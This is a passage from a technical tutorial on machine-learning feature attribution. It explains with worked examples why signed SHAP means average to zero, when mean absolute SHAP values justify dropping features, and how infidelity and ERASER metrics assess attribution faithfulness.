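| x1 | 2·x1 | 2, −2 | 0 | 2 |
| x2 | x2·x3/2 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x3 | x2·x3/2 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Flipping x2 always changes the output by 2, but its signed mean is zero, the same as that of x4, which has no effect on the output. The product x2·x3 is +1 for half the inputs and −1 for the other half, so x2 raises the output as often as it lowers it. Even x1, the most influential feature, has a signed mean of zero.

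### Why the signed mean of SHAP is always zero

The zeros in that column do not come from the symmetry of the small model. They follow from the definition of SHAP, provided that the background is the data distribution and the averages are finite. Write m(S) for the average of v(S) over inputs drawn from the data. The Shapley formula is a weighted sum, so we can average it term by term:

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi_i(X)] = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[m(S \cup \{i\}) - m(S)\big]$$

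For conditional SHAP, v(S) is the average output among inputs that share certain values. The law of total expectation says that if we average these group averages, weighting each group by how common it is, we get the overall average:

$$m(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S]\big] = \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

This number is the same for every S, so every bracket in the sum is zero, and so is the signed mean. Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023) make the same observation about conditional SHAP in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* and call averaging the local scores "pointless".

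Interventional SHAP needs a different argument, because m(S) can vary with S when the features are dependent. Let B be the background draw, which is independent of X and has the same distribution. Then

$$m(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X_S, B_{\bar S})\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(B_S, X_{\bar S})\big] = m(\bar S)$$

The middle step swaps X and B, which can't change the average because they are independent draws from the same distribution. So a set of features and its complement have the same average value.

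Now take any set S without i, and let T contain all the features outside S and i. The complement of S ∪ {i} is T, and the complement of S is T ∪ {i}. It follows that

$$m(S \cup \{i\}) - m(S) = m(T) - m(T \cup \{i\}) = -\big[m(T \cup \{i\}) - m(T)\big]$$

On average, whatever feature i adds to S, it takes away from T. The two contributions also have equal weight, since T has n − |S| − 1 members and moving from S to T only swaps the two factorials in the weight. They cancel, and the signed mean is zero. (With a single feature, S and T are both empty, and the only contribution equals its own negative.)

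We can see the cancellation by using orders of features instead of sets. Reversing any order puts the features that came after i before it, so i's average contribution changes sign.

To see this with dependent features, suppose that x2 and x3 in the small model agree three times out of four, so their product averages 0.5. If x2 joins first, it comes from the input while x3 still comes from the background. The two are then independent, and the average product falls from 0.5 to 0. If x2 joins after x3, both come from the same input, and the average rises from 0 to 0.5. At a single input, x2 scores (x2·x3 − 0.5)/2. This is 0.25 for the three quarters of inputs where the two agree and −0.75 for the rest, so it averages zero.

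Integrated gradients has the same property if we draw its baselines from the data, an option that Sarpong and Commey list beside fixed baselines. Swapping the input x with the baseline x′ reverses the sign of the factor x_i − x′_i. The straight line between the two points stays the same, and so does the average slope along it. The score of every feature therefore changes sign:

$$\phi_i(x', x) = -\phi_i(x, x')$$

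where the first argument is the input and the second is the baseline. If both come from the data, each pair is as likely in one direction as in the other, and the average is zero. Interventional SHAP works the same way underneath. Merrick and Taly prove that it is an average of Shapley values computed against single reference inputs, and each of those changes sign when input and reference trade places.

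Completeness alone does not guarantee this result. It makes the features' signed means sum to zero, because the average output minus itself is zero, but one feature can still have a positive mean and another a negative one. Suppose we always add x2 before x3 instead of averaging over orders. With the dependent features above, x2 then has an interventional mean of −0.5 and x3 a mean of +0.5.

This result makes signed averages of SHAP values useless for auditing. One of Merrick and Taly's toy models recommends hiring every man and no women from an applicant pool that is 90% men. Interventional SHAP gives the feature "is male" a score of 0.1 for each man and −0.9 for each woman. The average is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, even though sex is the only feature the model uses, while the mean absolute attribution is 0.18.

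On a finite dataset, the identity is exact if every row is used both as an input to explain and as a background row. So a nonzero signed mean that isn't due to sampling error comes from a bug or a background that doesn't match the data, and is not evidence about how the model uses the feature.

### Where the identity does not apply

Some averages escape the identity. Here are the signed means for the small model, with its original independent features:

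| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, background from the data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baselines from the data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 1, 1, 1) | −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Raw gradient | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The raw gradient doesn't compare the input with anything, so there is nothing to swap. Its average for x1 is the coefficient 2. But the gradient for x2 is x3, which averages zero, so its average doesn't distinguish x2 from x4 either.

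A fixed baseline breaks the symmetry between input and reference. With the baseline (1, 1, 1, 1), the score of x1 is 2·(x1 − 1), which is 0 or −4 and averages −2. The three features the model uses all have nonzero means, which sum to −3, the average output of 0 minus the baseline's output of 3. With the zero baseline, the means are zero again, but only because of this model and this data. If a model uses a single feature, a fixed baseline gives that feature a signed mean of zero whenever the baseline's output equals the average output. A zero mean from a fixed baseline therefore does not prove that a feature is unused.

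A mismatch between the background and the data has a similar effect. To save time, people often use K-means clustering to compress the background into a few representative points. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) argues that this changes the quantity SHAP estimates, because that quantity is defined in terms of the background. Take f = x1², with x1 drawn from a standard normal distribution. The best two-point summary has points at about ±0.80, where the output is 0.64. The average output over the real data is 1, so the mean signed attribution to x1 is 0.36 instead of zero.

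The mismatch can also be deliberate. Merrick and Taly suggest explaining a rejected loan application by comparing it with accepted ones. The scores need not cancel when averaged over all rejected applications, and these averages sum across features to the difference between the two groups' average outputs. In the small model, x1 has an average score of 2 over the inputs with x1 = 1 when they are compared with the whole population. Signed averages are informative here because they describe how one group differs from another.

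*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) defines a "global Shapley value" as the signed mean of local Shapley values over the data. Unlike the average for a fixed output, this mean is generally not zero, because the explained output changes between data points. For each point, it is the probability that the model assigns to that point's true label. The global values add up to the model's accuracy, if we sample its answers from its predicted probabilities, minus the accuracy it would have with no features.

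Suppose there are two equally common classes, x1 alone determines the class, and the model always gives the right class a probability of 1. Over random background inputs, the probability of any given label averages 1/2. So x1 scores 1/2 at every data point, and its signed mean is also 1/2. Swapping the input with the background draw now changes the average, because the label stays with the original input.

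The median is another signed summary, and AWS's *Create a SHAP Baseline for Models in Production* lists it as an option for global SHAP values. It can be nonzero even when the mean is zero. If f = x1, and x1 is 1 for a tenth of inputs and 0 for the rest, the scores are 0.9 and −0.1, with a mean of 0 and a median of −0.1. But a median of zero doesn't show that a feature is unused either. If x1 were instead usually 0 and occasionally +1 or −1, equally often, the median score would be zero.

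### Measuring size instead

Most tools avoid the problem by discarding the signs of the attributions. The SHAP package and InterpretML, another interpretability library, both rank features by mean absolute attribution over the training data (*Summarize with Caution*, 2022). Practitioners also use this average to decide which features to drop (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, 2025).

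*CIMLA* (2023) instead uses the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared score. It justifies this choice with linear models, where, if the features are independent, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient w_i times the feature's value minus its mean. If the features also have a variance of 1, the root mean square is |w_i|, the usual measure of importance in a linear model. The mean absolute attribution would be |w_i| times a factor that depends on the shape of the feature's distribution, about 0.80 for a normal distribution.

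*InstaSHAP* (2025) recommends checking the variance of a feature's scores. In its example, cos(2πx1) + sin(2πx2), the score of x1 is cos(2πx1), which is zero at x1 = 1/4 even though the model uses x1. The variance is positive because the score changes with the input. The signed mean of a feature's SHAP scores is zero, so their variance equals their mean square, which is CIMLA's measure before the square root.

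The variance check depends on that zero mean and does not carry over to other methods. In the small model, the gradient along x1 is 2 at every input, so its variance is zero even though x1 is the feature the model uses most.

Kelen and colleagues object that the mean absolute attribution has no theoretical foundation. They keep the signs, but instead of explaining the output, they explain the squared error of predicting a target from only some of the features. If the target is the small model's own output, the expected squared error is 5 when no features are known. Knowing x1 reduces it by 4, and knowing both x2 and x3 reduces it by 1. Averaged over the possible orders of revealing the features, the four features' reductions are 4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 5.

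These averages can't cancel, because with the conditional rule an extra feature never increases the expected squared error. They also divide up a definite total, whereas the mean squares of the SHAP values (4, 0.25, 0.25 and 0) add up to only 4.5. That is a minor defect when the aim is to separate x2 from x4, because both measures do so and the signed mean of the scores could not.

Taking absolute values before averaging over the inputs does not prevent every cancellation, because SHAP has already averaged each attribution over the background. Merrick and Taly explain a bike-rental model's prediction of 210 rentals for a certain hour. The hour of the day has a mean attribution of only 3, compared with 47 for temperature. But when they compared the input with one reference at a time, the hour had the largest absolute attribution in over 60% of the comparisons. Its attribution was strongly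 positive for some references and strongly negative for others. Merrick and Taly recommend checking the variance and interquartile range of these single-reference attributions before relying on the mean.

### Unfaithful scores that average zero

The other backwards inference starts from a feature that we know the model ignores. If its scores average zero, the method has passed a test that any faithful method must pass, but many unfaithful methods pass it too. The test can still expose some bad methods. For example, Gevaert and Saeys mention a rule that gives every feature a score of 1 for any model and any input. Under that rule x4 would average 1, so the rule would fail the test.

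Random scores can have zero expected attribution without being faithful to the model. If a coin toss gives each feature a score of +1 or −1, without running the model, every feature has an expected score of zero, including x4. The null condition still fails because x4 scores +1 or −1 at every input. The mean absolute attribution shows this failure, since it is 1 for every feature.

Adding completeness to the test does not help much. Let ε_i be the coin toss for feature i and ε̄ the average of the tosses. The rule

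$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]}{n} + \varepsilon_i - \bar\varepsilon$$

is complete, because the noise terms add up to zero and the first terms add up to the required difference. Each feature's expected score over the data is also zero. At x = (1, 1, −1, 1), where the output is 1, the tosses (1, −1, 1, −1) give the scores (1.25, −0.75, 1.25, −0.75). These add up to 1 but contain no information about which features produced it.

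The counterexample also works without noise, in which case the rule divides the output equally among the features. In the small model, the signed mean attribution is then zero for all four features, and the mean absolute attribution is 0.5.

People do not use coin tosses to explain models, but they do use conditional SHAP, and it can pass the same test while crediting a feature that the model ignores. Let f = x1, and let x1 and x2 be standard normal features with a correlation of 0.8. The expected value of x1 given x2 is then 0.8·x2, so the conditional rule gives

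$$v(\varnothing) = 0 \qquad v(\{1\}) = x_1 \qquad v(\{2\}) = 0.8\,x_2 \qquad v(\{1,2\}) = x_1$$

If x2 joins first, it adds 0.8·x2. If it joins after x1, it adds nothing. Its score is the average of the two:

$$\phi_2(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8\,x_2 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_1) = 0.4\,x_2$$

The remainder, x1 − 0.4·x2, goes to x1. Since x2 is positive as often as it is negative, its attribution has a signed mean of zero. The average size of a standard normal variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so the mean absolute attribution is 0.4 × 0.80, or about 0.32, for x2 and about 0.58 for x1. Interventional SHAP gives x2 an attribution of 0 and gives x1 its own value, so the mean absolute attribution of x1 is about 0.80.

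Gevaert and Saeys use the same model, with an unspecified correlation σ, to show that conditional SHAP violates functional null. They give the score of x2 at x = (0, 1) as −σ/2, but that is the score of x1, and their own formula gives +σ/2 for x2. Their conclusion still holds because the score is nonzero either way. With a correlation of 0.8, the scores at this input are −0.4 for x1 and +0.4 for x2. They sum to 0 because the output equals the average output, which is 0.

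The credit for x2 is wrong at every input except those with x2 = 0, if it is read as a measure of what the model computes rather than of association. The signed average is still zero because the positive and negative errors cancel. The mean absolute attribution is 0.32, but only someone who already knows that the model ignores x2 could recognize this as an error, since a moderately important feature could have the same score.

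A mean absolute attribution of zero is stronger evidence that a feature is unused, but it is not proof, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues show with data that lie on a ring. The table lists which implications hold, where "converse" means inferring the first column from the second.

| If | Then | Does it hold? | Does the converse hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model ignores a feature | Its score is zero at every input | Yes for interventional SHAP, integrated gradients, raw gradients and occlusion; no for conditional SHAP | Not for every method: a rule can give every feature zero |
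| A feature's score is zero at every input in the data | Its mean absolute attribution is zero | Yes | Yes, apart from inputs with zero probability |
| A feature's mean absolute attribution is zero | Its signed mean is zero | Yes | No: x2 in the small model has 0.5 and 0 |
| The model ignores a feature | Its mean absolute attribution is zero | Yes, if the method meets the null condition | No: the ring |
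| The model ignores a feature | Its signed mean is zero | Yes, if the method meets the null condition; also for conditional SHAP with the data as background | No: with the data as background, SHAP gives every feature a signed mean of zero |
| A method meets the null condition | Every ignored feature has a signed mean of zero | Yes | No: coin tosses, equal division in the small model, conditional SHAP |

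## When an average attribution of zero shows that a feature can be dropped

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a mean absolute attribution of zero is a good reason to drop a feature if we shuffle each column of the data before computing the scores. They also show that it isn't a good reason without the shuffling, even with exact SHAP values and unlimited data.

They define dropping precisely. We can discard feature i over a set of inputs if any two inputs in the set that agree on all the other features have the same output:

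$$a_j = b_j \ \text{for all } j \neq i \;\Longrightarrow\; f(a) = f(b)$$

Some function g of the other features then reproduces f on the whole set, so nobody needs to know x_i.

Whether a feature can be dropped depends on the set of inputs considered, such as the data support or the extended support. The extended support contains every combination of feature values that appear in the data, even if those values never appear together. In the copied-feature example, where f = x1 and x2 always equals x1 in the data, we can drop x1 over the data support because x2 supplies the same value. We can't drop it over the extended support, which also contains inputs like (1, −1).

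### Zero at every data point

In the main example from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the data lie on a ring in the plane. The output of f varies with x1 on the ring, even between points with the same x2. But the interventional SHAP value of x1 is zero at every point of the ring.

This can happen because interventional SHAP also runs the model on mixed inputs that are off the ring. No real input occurs there, so f can take any value there. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose these values to cancel the effect of x1 on the ring. A SHAP value is a weighted sum of outputs of f, so they used a linear program. They divided the plane into grid cells, required the score of x1 to be zero in every cell of the ring, and maximized the difference in output between two cells with the same x2.

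A ring of four points is enough to work the effect by hand. Let the data be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all equally common, and let f = x1·(1 − 4·x2²). The outputs are as follows, with the data points in bold:

| | x1 = −1 | x1 = 0 | x1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 = 1 | 3 | **0** | −3 |
| x2 = 0 | **−1** | 0 | **1** |
| x2 = −1 | 3 | **0** | −3 |

The average output over the data is 0. Consider the point (1, 0). If x1 joins first, x2 comes from the background, where it is 0 half the time and ±1 the other half. The average output falls from 0 to half of 1 plus half of −3, which is −1, so x1 contributes −1. If x1 joins second, x2 is already fixed at 0 and the average output rises from 0 to 1, so x1 contributes +1. The two contributions cancel, so x1 scores zero. The same happens with the signs reversed at (−1, 0), and at the other two points both contributions are zero.

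On these four points, f equals x1. We could discard x2 over the data but not x1, since (1, 0) and (−1, 0) differ only in x1 and have different outputs. SHAP ranks x2 above x1. The mean absolute attribution is 0 for x1, so by completeness x2 receives all the attribution, with a mean absolute value of 0.5.

### Zero on the extended support

The off-ring outputs that hide x1 also give it away, because its score is not zero there. At the four corners of the table, x1 scores −2 or +2. Theorem 6 in the paper turns this into a general test: f ignores feature i over the extended support if and only if

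$$\phi_i(x) = 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the extended support}$$

We have to check the scores on a larger set of inputs, but the background distribution can stay the same. If the data already fill the extended support, zero scores at every data point are enough to show that the feature can be dropped.

One direction is the null condition, which interventional SHAP meets. The other direction has a short proof when there are only two features. Write a(x1) for the average output with x1 fixed and x2 drawn from the background, b(x2) for the reverse, and m for the average output over the data. If x1 scores zero everywhere, the Shapley formula gives

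$$f(x_1, x_2) = b(x_2) + m - a(x_1)$$

We now hold x1 fixed and average both sides over x2. The left side becomes a(x1), and the right side becomes a constant minus a(x1). So a(x1) equals half that constant for every x1, which means that f depends only on x2. The averaging step pairs each x1 with every possible x2, so it is valid only if the equation holds on the whole extended support, not just on the ring.

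For more features, Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat SHAP as an operator that turns the function f into the function φ_i, and they split it in two:

$$\phi_i = A_i f - B_i f$$

Here A_i f is the weighted average of v(S ∪ {i}) over all sets S without i, and B_i f is the same average of v(S). B_i f doesn't depend on x_i, because its value for feature i always comes from the background. If the scores are zero everywhere, A_i f equals B_i f, so A_i f doesn't depend on x_i either.

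It remains to get from A_i f back to f. The operator A_i is invertible, and it turns functions that ignore x_i into functions that ignore x_i. In a finite-dimensional space, an invertible operator that maps a subspace into itself covers the whole subspace, so no function from outside can land in it. Since A_i f ignores x_i, f must ignore it too. (The paper reduces the infinite-dimensional case to this one.)

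Most of the proof shows that A_i is invertible. Each v(S) comes from an averaging step, and repeating that step changes nothing, so the step's eigenvalues are 0 or 1. When S ∪ {i} contains all d features, there is nothing to average, and the term returns f itself with weight 1/d. If we could diagonalize all the averaging steps at once, every eigenvalue of A_i would be at least 1/d, so A_i would be invertible. With dependent features we can't always do that, because the order of the steps can matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the steps generate a solvable Lie algebra, which is a weaker property than commuting. Lie's theorem then gives a basis in which all the steps are upper triangular, and their diagonal entries give the same bound of 1/d.

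### How small is small enough

Computed scores are rarely exactly zero, so a usable test has to allow for small ones. Theorem 11 does this for the extended distribution, in which each feature keeps its own distribution but is independent of the others. Suppose that f lies between 0 and 1, and that the mean absolute attribution of feature i is at most ε, with both the inputs and the background drawn from the extended distribution. Then some function g that ignores x_i satisfies

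$$\mathbb{E}^*\big[(f(X) - g(X))^2\big] < d^2\varepsilon$$

where E* is the average over the extended distribution.

The proof takes g to be A_i⁻¹B_i f, so that f − g equals A_i⁻¹ applied to the scores. With independent features, the bound on the eigenvalues means that A_i⁻¹ can enlarge a function's root mean square by a factor of at most d. That gives

$$\mathbb{E}^*\big[(f-g)^2\big] \le d^2\,\mathbb{E}^*\big[\phi_i^2\big] \le d^2\,\mathbb{E}^*|\phi_i|$$

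The last step holds because the scores lie between −1 and 1, where squaring a number never makes it larger in size.

The bound is very loose. If f lies between 0 and 1, the constant 1/2 is never off by more than 0.5, so it achieves a squared error of 0.25 or less without using any features. A bound above 0.25 is therefore worthless, and ε has to be below 0.25/d²:

| Number of features | ε must be below |
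|---|---|
| 4 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.0025 |
| 32 | 0.00024 |
| 100 | 0.000025 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues list a wastewater study that used mean absolute SHAP values to pick the top 4 of 32 features. To get any guarantee about one of the other 28, its score would have to be below 0.00024 on a scale where the whole output runs from 0 to 1. (In practice, they find, scientists mostly use the ranking to choose features for closer study, and are careful about deleting the rest.)

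Much of the looseness comes from the last step of the proof, which we can skip by averaging squared scores instead of absolute ones. If one of 10 features scores +0.02 or −0.02 at every input, the mean absolute attribution gives a useless bound of 100 × 0.02 = 2, while the mean square gives an informative bound of 100 × 0.0004 = 0.04.

The factor d² is also a worst case. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, connect SHAP to the functional ANOVA, which splits a function of independent features into a constant, terms in single features, terms in pairs, and so on. The terms are uncorrelated with one another. SHAP divides each term equally among its features, as the formula in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) makes explicit:

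$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{f_S(x_S)}{|S|}$$

A term in k features therefore adds only 1/k² of its mean square to the mean square of φ_i, while dropping feature i loses the whole term. The factor d² is needed only if feature i acts entirely through an interaction of all d features. If no interaction involves more than two features, a factor of 4 is enough, however many features there are.

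The small model f = 2·x1 + x2·x3 shows the difference. Its outputs run from −3 to 3, so we rescale them to [0, 1] by adding 3 and dividing by 6. The mean absolute attribution of x2 is then 0.083, and Theorem 11 gives a bound of 16 × 0.083 = 1.33. The mean square attribution is 0.0069, which gives a bound of 0.11 with a factor of 16 and 0.028 with a factor of 4. The last bound equals the squared error from dropping x2.

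### Shuffling the columns

We can't usually sample from the extended distribution directly, but shuffling comes close. The procedure has four steps:

1. Put the data in a table with one row per input and one column per feature.
2. Shuffle each column separately. Every feature keeps its values, but the rows now combine values from different inputs.
3. Run KernelSHAP on the shuffled table, using its rows both as the background and as the inputs to explain.
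4. Average the absolute scores of the feature over the rows.

The model and the code of the SHAP package stay the same. In the four-point ring, a quarter of the shuffled rows fall on the corners, where x1's attribution is −2 or +2, so its mean absolute attribution rises from 0 to 0.5.

KernelSHAP doesn't compute v(S) for all 2^d sets of features. It samples some sets, fits a weighted linear regression that predicts v(S) from the features in S, and returns the coefficients as scores. Theorem 12 extends the guarantee to these scores, with an error term η:

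$$\mathbb{E}^*\big[(f(X) - g(X))^2\big] < d^2(\varepsilon + \eta)$$

The term η is the largest gap for any feature between the average that KernelSHAP returns and the average it would approach with unlimited samples.

Covert and Lee (2020) point out in *Improving KernelSHAP* that KernelSHAP's limit is the exact Shapley value, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues take their formula for the limit from that paper. So η measures how far KernelSHAP's averages are from the true ones, and Theorem 12 follows from Theorem 11 if we add η to ε. Bhattacharjee and colleagues understate this connection when they present the result as independent of whether KernelSHAP approximates the true SHAP values.

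With 10 features, the guarantee is informative only if ε and η together are below 0.0025. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite Covert and Lee for the claim that η is small in theory and in practice, but the support is mostly empirical. Covert and Lee prove that standard KernelSHAP converges, but they find its rate hard to characterize and derive one only for an unbiased variant. In 250 repeated runs on one census income prediction, the standard version had almost no bias and much lower variance than the unbiased variant.

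*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) fills part of this gap. It shows that, for regression estimators of this kind, the mean squared error is close to a constant divided by the number of sampled sets, once that number is somewhat larger than the number of features. Making the typical error ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as many sets. The analysis assumes we know v(S) exactly for each sampled set, whereas the version of KernelSHAP in Theorem 12 estimates it from a single background row.

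### What the guarantee is worth on real data

Theorems 11 and 12 measure the error on shuffled data, but people want to drop features from a model that runs on real data. An average attribution of exactly zero shows that a feature can be dropped on real data too, because the extended support includes every real input. A small average attribution may not show this if the features are strongly correlated.

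Suppose there are ten features, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the real data, x2 to x10 are always equal, and x1 is independent of them. When x2 to x10 are equal, the model returns 1 if x1 = 1 and 0 if x1 = −1. Otherwise, it returns 1/2. On the real data, x1 alone therefore determines the output. Without x1, the best prediction is the constant 1/2, which has a squared error of 0.25.

After shuffling, x2 to x10 agree in only one in 256 rows. The feature x1 moves the output by 1/2 from its average in those rows and has no effect in the others, so its mean absolute attribution is 1/512, or about 0.002. This is below the threshold of 0.0025, and Theorem 11 gives a bound of 0.195. The bound is correct for the shuffled data, where dropping x1 causes an error of only 0.001, but on the real data the error is 0.25, as large as when using no features.

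Ordinary SHAP on the unshuffled data gets this case right, giving x1 a mean absolute attribution of 0.3 and each of the others about 0.02. On the ring, however, only the shuffled scores showed the dependence. So it is worth computing both and dropping a feature only if both are tiny, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove no guarantee for that combination.

If no input is more than K times as common in the real data as in the shuffled data, the error on the real data is at most K times the error on the shuffled data. K is 2 in the four-point ring and 256 in the ten-feature example, where the error on the real data is exactly 256 times the error on the shuffled data. If continuous data lie on a curve, a shuffled row almost never lands on it, so no finite K exists and we can't bound the error on the real data this way.

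Correlation can also make shuffled scores too large. If x1 and x2 are always equal, the model 5·x1 − 4·x2 returns x2 on every real input. We can therefore discard x1, but it still gets a large shuffled score.

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) constructs confidence intervals for mean absolute and mean squared SHAP values of the true relationship between the features and an outcome, rather than of a fitted model. The method assumes that mixing does not produce inputs much more often than they occur in the real data. This assumption generally fails when mixing produces inputs outside the data support, as on the ring, because there are no observations of the outcome for those inputs.

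### Other ways to choose features

Bhattacharjee and colleagues posted their paper in March 2025, and the Conference on Learning Theory published it that summer with the same main results. They don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for removing features, and they state that better methods exist. But using SHAP this way is common, and they aim to give people who already do it a sound method.

We can test whether a fixed model needs a feature on shuffled data without using SHAP. We take a shuffled row, replace the feature's value with another random draw from its column, and record the squared change in the output. Half the average squared change equals the smallest mean squared error that any g without the feature can achieve. In the small model, redrawing x2 flips it half the time, and each flip changes the output by 2, so the average squared change is 2. Half of that is 1, which is the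 variance of the lost term x2·x3.

Dividing this quantity by the variance of the output gives the total Sobol' index, a standard measure in engineering. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) treats an input with a low total index as unimportant and allows freezing it at a default value. The index takes two model runs per row to compute and needs no factor of d². Like Theorem 11, it describes the shuffled data.

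Often the aim is instead to learn which features a new model would need to predict the outcome. The usual tools include leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), which compares the prediction error with and without a feature. Zheng and Raskutti (2026) argue in *MinShap* that Shapley averages suit this purpose poorly because they measure a feature's contribution, not its redundancy. In one of their examples, x1 influences x2, x2 influences x3, and only x3 influences the outcome directly. x1 and x2 add nothing once x3 is known, but their Shapley values, measured by how much each feature improves the prediction, are 1/3 and 5/6, compared with 11/6 for x3.

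Zheng and Raskutti replace the average over feature orders with the minimum, so a feature counts as redundant if it adds nothing in at least one order. This relies on what they call null monotonicity, the assumption that a feature that adds nothing to some set of features also adds nothing to any larger set. The small model violates this assumption. If the outcome is f itself, knowing x2 alone doesn't improve the prediction, so its minimum is zero and the rule would discard it. The rule would discard x3 for the same reason, but dropping either feature loses the whole product x2·x3.

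## Matching the size and direction of effects

A feature that the model uses needs more than a nonzero score: the score should also have the right size and sign. In the small model f = 2·x1 + x2·x3, SHAP gives the input x = (1, 1, −1, 1) the scores (2, −0.5, −0.5, 0). We can compare them with what happens when we flip one feature at a time:

| Flipped feature | Output before | Output after | Drop | SHAP score |
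|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | −3 | 4 | 2 |
| x2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | −0.5 |
| x3 | 1 | 3 | −2 | −0.5 |
| x4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The SHAP scores have the right signs but the wrong relative sizes. Flipping x1 changes the output by 4 and flipping x2 changes it by 2, a ratio of 2 to 1, but the ratio of their scores is 4 to 1. Rescaling all the scores by the same factor can't fix this. The ratios differ because SHAP splits the credit for the product between x2 and x3, although flipping either one reverses the product's sign.

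Completeness does not prevent the mismatch, because it constrains only the sum of the scores.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tests the order of the scores separately from their size. If one feature has a larger score than another, changing it should move the output more than changing the other by the same amount. SHAP passes this test here, but scores can be in the right order and still have the wrong sizes. The paper's summary metric compares only the features with the largest and smallest scores. In the small model those are x1 and x4, so the metric can't detect that x2's score is out of proportion.

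### Predicted and observed changes

Ancona and colleagues checked sizes by correlation. They added up the scores of a set of features and compared the sum with the drop in output when those features were set to zero. Correlation ignores scale, though, so multiplying every score by ten leaves it unchanged. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced it with a mean squared error, which they call infidelity:

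$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\Big(\sum_i I_i\,\phi_i - \big[f(x) - f(x - I)\big]\Big)^2\Big]$$

The perturbation I is a random vector that we subtract from the input. The sum is the drop in output that the scores predict, and the term in square brackets is the actual drop. Lower infidelity is better.

Since the formula multiplies each score by the size of the change, the scores must be per unit of change, like slopes. Yeh and colleagues call these local scores, and call contributions to the output global scores. To convert a global score to a local one, we divide it by the difference between the feature's value and its reference value. With a reference of zero, the SHAP scores become (2, −0.5, 0.5, 0). The occlusion scores (2, −1, −1, 0) become (2, −1, 1, 0), which is the gradient. Occlusion and the gradient gave x3 opposite signs, but in this model they are the same attribution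 in different units, because the output is linear in each feature separately.

That leaves two rival attributions, and which has the lower infidelity depends on the perturbation:

| Perturbation | Gradient | SHAP, per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip one feature, chosen at random | 0 | 0.5 |
| Flip each feature with probability 1/2 | 4 | 1.5 |

For single flips, the gradient predicts drops of 4, −2, −2 and 0, all correct. SHAP predicts drops of 4, −1, −1 and 0, so it is off by 1 in two of the four cases. But if x2 and x3 flip together, their product stays the same and so does the output. The gradient then predicts a rise of 4 and SHAP a rise of 2. With random flips this happens a quarter of the time, and the gradient's larger error outweighs its advantage on single flips.

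Neither attribution is the best possible for random flips. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, give the minimizer as a least-squares formula:

$$\phi^* = \big(\mathbb{E}[I I^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[I\,(f(x) - f(x - I))\big]$$

In the small model, this gives the scores (1.8, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2), with an infidelity of 1.2. The unused x4 now has a score as large as those of x2 and x3. The product is at its lowest value at this input, so random flips raise it by 1 on average. The formula is a regression without a constant term, so it spreads that average rise over the features, including x4. Adding a constant term would bring x4's score to zero, but it would do the same to x2 and x3. An attribution can therefore have the lowest possible infidelity and still violate the null condition.

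Yeh and colleagues prove that several familiar methods are each optimal for a particular perturbation:

| Perturbation | Optimal attribution |
|---|---|
| Move the whole input to a fixed baseline | Any complete attribution |
| Change one feature by a tiny amount | Gradient |
| Set one feature to zero | Occlusion |
| Set random sets of features to zero, with Shapley weights | Shapley value |

All but the gradient must be converted from local to global scores. The Shapley weights are largest for very small and very large sets. The weight for the full set is infinite, which forces completeness.

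Choosing one of these perturbations therefore determines which method scores best, so the evaluator needs a reason for the choice that does not depend on the method under test. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing square patches, because when a single pixel is missing, its neighbours still carry most of the same information.

### Keeping or removing the top features

Explanations of text classifiers often take the form of a rationale, which is a set of words that supports the prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven datasets in which people had marked such rationales, and proposed two measures of whether a model relied on a rationale R:

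$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R}) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_R)$$

Here f is the probability of the class the model originally predicted, x∖R is the text without the rationale, and x_R is the rationale alone. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the model's confidence, and low sufficiency, because the rationale alone almost preserves that confidence. Low sufficiency is a weaker condition than the logical sufficiency of abductive explanations, since it compares the text with only one altered version and guarantees nothing about others.

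To apply the measures to attribution scores, DeYoung and colleagues take the k words with the highest scores as the rationale. They set k to the average length of the human rationales in the dataset, or average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. The averaged version gave these results on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset:

| Source of the scores | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
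|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Gradient | 0.059 | 0.136 |
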